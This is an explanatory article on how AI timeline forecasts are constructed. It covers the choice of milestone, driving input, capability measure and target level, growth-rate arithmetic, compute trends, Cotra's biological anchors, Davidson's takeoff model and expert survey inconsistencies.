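# Choosing the inputs of AI timeline forecasts, and the role of present capability

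## The parts of an AI timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the coding at an AI company or outperforming people at every kind of work. Research groups, surveys of AI scientists and prediction websites all produce them, and their dates differ widely and change over time. On Metaculus, a website that pools many forecasters' predictions, the central date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expected an AI that could take over all of an AI company's research to arrive sometime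 in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). AI researchers in a large survey, by contrast, gave even odds that machines could do every human job by 2116.

Some of this spread comes from disagreement about the world, but a good deal of it comes from how people build their forecasts. A forecaster has to choose five parts. The milestone is the event the forecaster wants to date. The driving input is the quantity whose growth is expected to bring about that event, such as the amount of computing used to train AI models. The measure of capability is a scale for rating AI systems, such as a test score. The link is the rule that converts growth in the input into movement along that scale. The target level is the value on the scale at which the forecaster considers the milestone reached.

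*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, has all five parts. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The driving input is computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A curve relates the input to the measure. The target level is the time horizon at which the group judges that an AI could replace the coding staff. The group says that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

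Not every forecast keeps the parts separate. Forecasts based on biological anchors, which derive a target amount of compute from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution, use compute as both input and measure. A forecast that only extrapolates test scores over time has time as its only driving input.

### From a growth rate to a date

If the measure grows by the same factor every year, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

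years remaining = log(target level / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

With logarithms to base ten, the top of the fraction is the number of tenfold steps between today's systems and the target, and the bottom is the number of steps gained each year. As an invented example, suppose a measure stands at 1, the target is 1,000 and the measure grows fourfold a year. The gap is 3 tenfold steps and each year covers about 0.6 of a step, so reaching the target takes about 5 years. The table changes one term at a time.

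| Case | Present level | Target level | Yearly growth | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 1,000 | 4× | 5.0 |
| Target ten times higher | 1 | 10,000 | 4× | 6.6 |
| Present systems twice as good | 2 | 1,000 | 4× | 4.5 |
| Growth factor doubled | 1 | 1,000 | 8× | 3.3 |
| Growth factor halved | 1 | 1,000 | 2× | 10.0 |
| Growth nearly stalled | 1 | 1,000 | 1.2× | 37.9 |

A mistake about present capability, or about the capability a milestone requires, shifts the forecast date by the same number of years however far off the milestone is. If capability grows fourfold a year, a tenfold mistake shifts the date by about 1.7 years. A mistake about the growth rate changes the whole wait proportionally. If the milestone requires a thousandfold increase, halving the growth factor adds five years, while doubling the estimate of present capability removes only half a year. If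 it requires a tenfold increase, the same slowdown adds less than two years, while the doubled estimate still removes half a year. Arguments about how good current systems are therefore matter more, relative to arguments about growth, as the milestone gets closer.

The AI Futures Project has done this calculation for the revenue of the leading AI companies. Starting from about $20 billion in late 2025 and assuming 4.1-fold growth a year, it found that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The formula gives the same answer, 6.0 years. The weak point is the target, since, as the group concedes, nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI. Setting it at $10 trillion would bring the date forward by about a year and a half.

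The formula also assumes that growth stays constant, which it may not. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists limits on chip production, investment and energy as factors that would slow growth, and AI that speeds up AI research as one that would accelerate it.

The unit for forecasts driven by computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP. The growth rates also multiply, so if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold,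 effective compute grows twelvefold. At that rate it increases a thousandfold in 2.8 years, instead of the 5 years it would take through growth in training compute alone.

Nobody knows any of these terms exactly, so a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible date is. Forecasters often summarize it by its median, the date with half the probability on either side. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input from the range the forecaster finds plausible, computes the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that land in each year is the model's probability for that year.

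The resulting distribution usually stretches further towards late dates than early ones. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project started from a model's median of late 2030 for full coding automation and used his judgement to move it to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for unidentified errors in the model and possible data shortages. His final distribution had a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The last row of the table helps explain such long tails, because fast growth can bring arrival forward by only the few years that remain, while near-zero growth can delay it by decades.

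### Three families of input

What a forecaster can feed into this arithmetic falls into three families: resources going into AI, performance on tests, and effects in use.

Resources include training compute, chips, money and researchers, and they appeal to forecasters because their trends are regular. Compute trends follow from hardware economics, and Sarma and colleagues count them among the inputs with real predictive value. But the number of operations doesn't show what the finished model can do. The forecaster has to assume how resources translate into ability, and Sarma and colleagues also warn that input levels do not fix capability and that developers often keep the key figures private. AI researchers disagree about how resources translate into ability too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them to imagine that only half as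 much of each of five inputs had been available over the past decade. On average, respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but opinions on every input ranged widely, and the averages were close enough to count against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

Tests measure ability directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so different models can be compared on the same work. It shows whether a model completes those tasks, but forecasters have to assume that success carries over to work outside the test, where instructions are vaguer and there is no scoring rule. Sarma and colleagues also note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score near the top and the results no longer distinguish between them.

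Effects in use include revenue, adoption and coding uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise the output of software engineers. These measures come closest to what most people want to know, but they are the hardest to interpret because they require an estimate of what would have happened without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate this by experiment. In February 2026, it reported that a growing number of developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably pushed the measured speed-up below the true one (METR, 2026). Surveys have problems too. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the change in the value of that work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

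The three families can give very different results for the same company at the same time. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

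A forecaster who watched only the growth of training compute would have missed the acceleration. One who put the staff's figure of 12 into the formula as a growth rate would have made a worse mistake, because a person's output at their own tasks is not the same as how fast a company's models improve, and because the figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. The benchmark figure is the most reliable of these, though it also comes from an index the company keeps. Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

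### The milestone decides which evidence counts

The evidence relevant to the Automated Coder milestone is narrow and fairly plentiful. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied on the trend in coding time horizons, which the group considers the best single piece of evidence, and on market signs such as the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed an annualised $2.5 billion by early February. Robots' ability to fold laundry and national growth statistics have almost no bearing on this milestone.

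Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into something they can check, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A coding score is weak evidence for such an acceleration. The forecaster also needs to estimate how quickly firms will adopt what the laboratories build, which can take decades. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first took up electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this case but add that software spreads much faster than wiring did. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. On their account, an AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist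 who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Surveys show that forecasts of human-level AI vary widely with how the milestone is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, peer-reviewed version) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another concerned the full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

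An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already beat them at every occupation. Taken literally, the two dates cannot both be right. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The researchers who ran the survey do not know the cause. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question, unlike the HLMI question, followed a series about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think harder about obstacles. Grace and colleagues also suggest in the preprint that some respondents thought the occupations question required employers to adopt the machines. The wording ruled this out ("Think feasibility, not adoption"), but the mistake is easy to make. The RAND review itself describes full automation of labour as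 requiring economic deployment.

Other answers were also inconsistent. In the pooled forecast, HLMI was 24 years away, but solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which is a single kind of task, was 27 years away. The forecast for HLMI also depended on the question's format. It was 17 years for respondents who named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance, and 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines both formats. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so 2047 is the median of the averaged curve and may differ from the middle respondent's forecast.

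The gap remains in a newer survey round, which researchers answered in December 2024 and whose results appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, still 56 years apart. Both dates have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds, and that shift is better evidence about expert opinion than any single date. If a forecaster wants one date from the experts, the choice of question affects it more than anything the respondents learned between rounds.

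Forecasters can still disagree about a carefully worded forecast. The 2027 forecast from Lifland and colleagues concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all the human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, used the same milestone and had read the same METR assessment, but he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

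## Choosing the quantity that drives the forecast

Forecasters mostly pick their driving input from seven candidates: calendar time, spending, chip price-performance (how much computing a dollar buys), training compute (the number of operations used to train a model), algorithmic progress, research labour and data. Several of these are links in one chain. Money buys chips, the chips run for months to supply the training compute, and the algorithms determine how much ability that compute produces. Researchers improve the algorithms, partly by running experiments on more chips. A forecaster who picks one link as the driver has to make assumptions about every link after it.

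The growth rates of the early links are fairly consistent. *Trends in AI*, a page of growth rates that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the rise in training costs at 3.5-fold a year and the rise in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute. The series cover different years, so the match is partly luck, but the rates still suggest that about three-quarters of compute growth (counted in orders of magnitude) comes from higher spending and one-quarter from better chips.

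### How fast each candidate grows

A forecast driven by calendar time needs no estimate of its input, but the trend holds only while the factors behind it keep growing as before. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Extrapolating the earlier trend by date would not have predicted this change. It is also hard to tell from past data whether progress follows time or compute because, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes, time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

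Analysts estimate spending from company accounts, press reports and chip rental prices, and the growth rate depends on what they count. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers only doubled each year.

Epoch AI measures chip price-performance as the computing power that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought each quarter, adjusted for inflation. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so an analyst who looked at only one of these periods would have badly misjudged the trend.

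There are well-documented methods for estimating training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, describes two. If the developer has published the model's design, the analyst counts the operations needed to process one training example, then multiplies by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilization rate, typically 33%. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. OpenAI aimed to be accurate to within a factor of two or three. At today's growth rate, which Epoch AI puts at four- to sixfold a year (90% confidence interval), a threefold error equals about eight months of growth.

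Some forecasters prefer the world's total computing power to the compute in single training runs. Figures for this total need care because the installed stock and yearly sales grow at different rates. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. But Epoch AI also reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth rate will fall towards it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is based on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, projected that the stock would grow 2.25-fold a year between March 2025 and December 2027.

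Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure because it can't be observed directly. An analyst has to find models from different years that perform equally well on a test, estimate the compute used to train each, and attribute the savings to better methods. Errors in the compute estimates or an unrepresentative test will distort the result. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast relied on the only such study at the time and set the rate of progress too low.

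Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from increases in scale. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year and better methods supplied the other third, algorithmic efficiency grew roughly 2- to 2.2-fold a year. This rate is very sensitive to the split. With compute growing fivefold a year, crediting scale with three-quarters of the improvement implies algorithmic progress of 1.7-fold a year, and crediting it with half implies fivefold. A thousandfold rise in effective compute would take 3.2 years at the slower rate and 2.1 at the faster one, a difference as large as that produced by the whole 90% interval for training compute. The rate of algorithmic progress is also unlikely to be constant, since METR concluded that faster compute scaling did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

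Research labour has no comparable series. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts publications and conference attendance, which only loosely track the number of people improving frontier models. Company accounts should be a better source, but Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs when it broke down spending at three AI companies. Headcount also becomes a poorer measure as AI takes on part of the work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. To count that use as labour, a forecaster would have to know how much human research each dollar of it replaces.

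BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide deck from an investment firm, reproduces an Epoch AI series in which the number of words used to train notable language models grew 260% a year, or 3.6-fold. Adding this to compute growth would double-count it, because analysts already multiply by the number of training examples when they calculate training compute. Data deserves separate treatment mainly as a possible limit, if developers run short of useful text.

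| Driver | Unit | Growth a year | Years for a tenfold rise | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Years | Fixed | n/a | None in the input, but the trend may break |
| Spending on training | Dollars | 3.5× | 1.8 | 2× to 4×, depending on what analysts count |
| Chip price-performance | Operations per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 | Gains come in spurts |
| Training compute | FLOP | 5× | 1.4 | 4× to 6× (90% interval) |
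| Algorithmic progress | Fall in compute for equal performance | About 2.2× | 2.9 | 1.7× to 5×, depending on the share credited to scale |
| Research labour | People or wages | No standard series | n/a | Large, since AI now does part of the work |
| Data | Words | 3.6× | 1.8 | Covers notable language models only |

### Why forecasters settled on compute

OpenAI gave the basic reason for using compute in a 2018 analysis, which said that algorithms and data were difficult to track but "compute is unusually quantifiable". An arithmetic operation is a physical event that means the same thing in a 1959 perceptron as in a modern language model. The record is also long, as the database behind Epoch AI's figures covers more than 3,700 models going back to 1950.

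Training compute also spans about twelve orders of magnitude, so rough measurements are good enough. A small vision network in Epoch AI's table for 2010 took 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP to train, while Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. A threefold error at either end would change the slope of the line by about 4%.

Unlike most things forecasters care about, future compute is partly visible in advance. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so analysts can already estimate some of 2028's computing power from construction plans. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Short-range spending forecasts can also be accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the big technology companies' capital expenditure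 would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it was $156.1 billion by Epoch AI's own measure.

Capability has none of these advantages. It has no natural unit, most tests of it saturate before they produce a long record, and no company publishes a schedule of what its models will be able to do in 2028.

Forecasters have reasons to use compute besides convenience. OpenAI argued in 2018 that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably, at least within many areas, and the two-thirds estimate also supports using it. But a forecaster with one precise series and several vague ones will be tempted to explain everything with the precise one, even though how much ability each operation adds is still a guess.

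### The dispute over "AI and Compute"

People argued over this problem after OpenAI published "AI and Compute" in 2018. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. The company thought it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term, and its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, cited the trend in arguing that near-term AGI was plausible. Two researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford thought the same data supported much less exciting conclusions.

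Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, looked at who would pay. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. The price of computing was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets, and he calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to put $20 billion into one experiment, about the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could manage 5 to 6 years if it spent 1% of GDP, as it had at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Specialised chips that cut costs a further thousandfold would add 3 to 4 years, which is how Carey arrived at an outer limit of about ten. (His working fails to invert one growth rate, which makes the spending limits a few months too long.)

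Carey was right that the pace could not last. If the 3.4-month doubling had continued from AlphaGo Zero until Grok 4 came out, the largest run would have grown more than a hundred-million-fold. It actually grew about 3,000-fold, based on Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero. His ceiling on company budgets has not held up as well. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), though that covers all the company's computing, not a single experiment.

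Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* raised a different objection. People had already seen how much AI had improved, so if compute had been growing faster than they realised, each unit of it had produced less improvement than they thought. They would also have overestimated how long its growth could last, so progress should slow fairly soon, and from a disappointing level. Garfinkel compared AI with drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has held steady. Observers treat that rising spending as bad news, and he asked why rising compute in AI should be seen differently.

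In March 2019, a participant in an online discussion of the two replies reduced the disagreement to an equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute is higher than people believed, one of the other terms has to change. The participant took Garfinkel to mean that algorithms must be worse than people thought, which restates his claim about returns on compute. The participant had first thought that AI must already be more capable than it looked. Which view is right depends on how precisely anyone can observe present capability.

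Another participant then asked whether Garfinkel would be right if there were a convincing measure of capability, with a known score for human-level AI. The first participant agreed that he would, provided people had already known where AI stood on the measure and how fast it was progressing. But no such measure seemed to exist, and the first participant admitted to focusing on compute partly because it was the easiest thing to measure. The questioner replied that an experienced researcher's impressions of progress work as a weak version of such a measure, and trusted forecasts extrapolated from them more than forecasts based on compute alone. The questioner also thought that people who had extrapolated from such impressions without knowing how fast compute was growing should now expect a later date.

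A small calculation makes the disagreement exact. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a sum:

log capability = log compute + log algorithms

Suppose compute turns out to be 2 orders of magnitude higher than a forecaster believed. The forecaster was unsure about both other terms, with a standard deviation (a typical size of error, here in orders of magnitude) of *a* for the quality of algorithms and *c* for observed capability. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the best correction is:

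fall in log algorithms = 2 × a² / (a² + c²)

The capability estimate rises by the rest of the 2. If *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.5, the forecaster has a good idea of what AI can do, and the algorithm estimate falls by 1.6 while the capability estimate rises by 0.4. This is close to Garfinkel's position. If *a* is still 1 but *c* is 2, the forecaster hardly knows what present systems can do, and the algorithm estimate falls by 0.4 while the capability estimate rises by 1.6.

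The effect on the date can be large. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks human-level AI is 4 orders of magnitude away and capability grows by one order a year, so the wait is 4 years. The forecaster then learns that compute growth will hit Carey's limit in 2 years, after which capability will grow only through falling chip prices, by one order every 4 years. If the forecaster knows present capability well, the estimated gap falls to 3.6 orders and the wait grows from 4 years to 8.4. If the forecaster knows it poorly, the estimated gap falls to 2.4 orders and the wait shrinks to 3.6 years.

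Today's forecasters face a version of Carey's limit. Leading AI companies have been expanding their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown, which they can do only while other users hold most of the supply. Once that changes, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend much more directly on total chip production. If training compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales recently have, a thousandfold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3. Money may also be getting tighter. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

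### Where the compute record has run out

In 2018, OpenAI's analysts could often count training operations directly because researchers published their designs. Frontier companies now mostly keep their designs private. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, although companies have released much stronger models since then. There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026.

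Even where estimates of training compute exist, they have become indirect. To estimate how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5, Epoch AI started from the size of the chip cluster and the length of the run, because it had better evidence for those than for the number of operations. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 chips, based partly on satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. The high ends of both ranges together imply 4.6 times as much compute as the low ends, a difference equal to nearly a year of growth in training compute.

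Newer models don't always use more training compute. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier (Epoch AI, 2025). Part of the reason is that developers had found they could get large gains from extra training in reasoning and from letting a model work longer on each question. Training compute figures leave out the compute used to answer users. These newer methods may also be why scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster after reasoning models arrived, while Epoch AI still describes training compute since 2020 with a single growth rate.

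A forecaster can switch to each company's total compute, which covers experiments, training and answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But about half of the 2025 total went to serving users, and most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. The estimates for some companies are also imprecise. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalent chips.

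A worse problem arises when analysts estimate a model's missing training compute from its performance. Our World in Data explains that compute estimates have three grades of confidence, and that the lowest, "speculative", may rest on the compute used for other models with similar capabilities. *Compute-intensive models*, a database table, lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the note "Training compute estimated from benchmark scores". Anyone who plots benchmark scores against compute with that model included is partly plotting the scores against themselves, and the relationship will look tighter than it is. Analysts should remove models with such estimates before fitting a curve.

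## Setting the target level in units of computation

A forecaster who uses compute as the input still has to decide how much is enough. The oldest approach is to estimate from biology how much computing a system as capable as a human would need, then work out when somebody could afford that much. This method needs almost no evidence about what current AI systems can do, and people were using it long before AI could do much.

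### Early estimates from the brain

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the retina, which scientists understood unusually well, to estimate that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would match the brain around 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique that mixes real and invented dialogue, credits Moravec with nearly getting the hardware right.

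Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated in 2001 that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, two thousand times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023. But if computing power grows a thousandfold every ten years, as Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec assumes, the difference between the two estimates changes the forecast by only 11 years. This tolerance for errors in the target is a big part of the method's appeal.

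Moravec and Kurzweil counted only the computing that a brain-like system uses while it runs. They left out the computing needed to train it.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy chose the training of a "transformative model" as her target in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). This is a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once enough copies of it were running. She asked how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 algorithms, and in what year an AI project could afford it. She used six biological anchors to answer the first question, which Epoch AI summarized in 2022.

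The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain does between birth and age 32. This gave about 10^27 FLOP, which Cotra thought was much too low because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure also implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's (a system that plays the video game StarCraft) would already have produced transformative AI. She raised the median to 10^28 and gave the anchor little weight.

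The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons evolved. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as fast as a nematode worm.

Three neural network anchors start from the brain's speed. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computing per "subjective second" as the brain does per second, a subjective second being the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in each second. For a language model that is three or four words. Training compute is then a product of three terms:

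training compute = compute per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The number of data points depends on the size of the model, and Cotra estimated it from experiments with existing networks. The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is clear almost at once when a model predicts text, but a task whose results show only months later requires millions of subjective seconds per data point. Cotra could not measure which case applied and considered this her largest source of uncertainty, so she split the range into three. Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, medium ones from there to about 12 days, and long ones up to about 32 years.

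The genome anchor assumes long horizons and a model that runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
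| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | n/a | 10% |

If we add up the weights from the top, we reach the halfway point inside the medium-horizon anchor, at very roughly 10^35 FLOP. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The gap was about 12 orders of magnitude, with huge uncertainty on both sides. Matthew Barnett, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022), notes that the combined distribution gives meaningful probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

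### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast three trends. She expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

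If we take 2.5 years for the algorithms, the rates after 2025 combine as follows:

2^(1/2) × 2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2.5) ≈ 2.5-fold growth in effective compute a year

At that rate, 12 orders of magnitude take about 31 years, from 2020 to 2051. This estimate leaves out the faster growth before 2025, which would make the date earlier, and the caps, which would make it later, but it is close to Cotra's result. Her full model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

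Cotra didn't present the model's output as her complete view. She thought it overstated the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years, because datasets, testing or regulation could delay a project that could afford the compute. Over many decades, she thought it understated the chance, because researchers would probably have found another way to build it by then.

### Where present capability enters

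Current AI systems affect this forecast in only one way: the compute that developers have already spent has not produced the milestone. Any target level below that amount must be wrong, and its probability has to go to the levels that remain:

new probability = old probability / (1 − probability ruled out)

Suppose a forecaster spreads the target evenly over 12 orders of magnitude. The first two have a 17% chance of containing it, and so do the next two. If developers cross the first two and nothing transformative appears, the chance for the next two rises from 17% to 20%, and the middle of the range moves from 6 orders above the starting point to 7. If effective compute grows by one order a year, the expected date has moved back one year after two years of waiting. A forecaster who learns only from the fact that transformative AI hasn't arrived will keep pushing the date back by about six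 months every year.

As Barnett describes, Cotra made a small adjustment of this kind because the lifetime anchor put substantial probability on amounts of compute that developers had already used. The adjustment would still be small now. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's units, ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. Removing that anchor entirely would raise the weight on the short-horizon anchor only from 15% to 15.8%.

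That is very little to learn from five years in which AI went from writing passable paragraphs to doing hours of skilled programming. The rule treats an AI system that narrowly misses the milestone the same as one that can't do anything. To use more of the observed progress, a forecaster needs a forecasting model with intermediate steps between today's systems and the target.

### Davidson's intermediate step

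Tom Davidson added such a step in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He asked how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them, weighting tasks by their economic value. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or 4 orders of magnitude.

Davidson added the step because AI that can do some of the work can help develop its successors. Yudkowsky had raised the same issue around 2004, when he asked Kurzweil why computing trends would continue at their old pace once machines were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of the machine researchers. In Davidson's model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), machine researchers accelerate the trend. He let AI take over tasks in hardware and software research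 before it could do everything, which shortened the timeline.

Davidson's median for the time between 20% and 100% was three years. Covering 4 orders of magnitude in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold a year. At a steady 3.6-fold a year, it would take more than seven years. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Davidson's changes moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

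### How the forecasts fared

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Alexander says forecasts now mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. To explain how a model with such good premises could end up about twenty years late, he relies on 2025 work by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

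| | Forecast | Forecast with algorithms corrected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute a year | 2.8× | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress a year | 1.3× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| Growth in effective compute a year | 3.6× | 8.3× | 10.7× |
| Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 13.1 | 11.7 |

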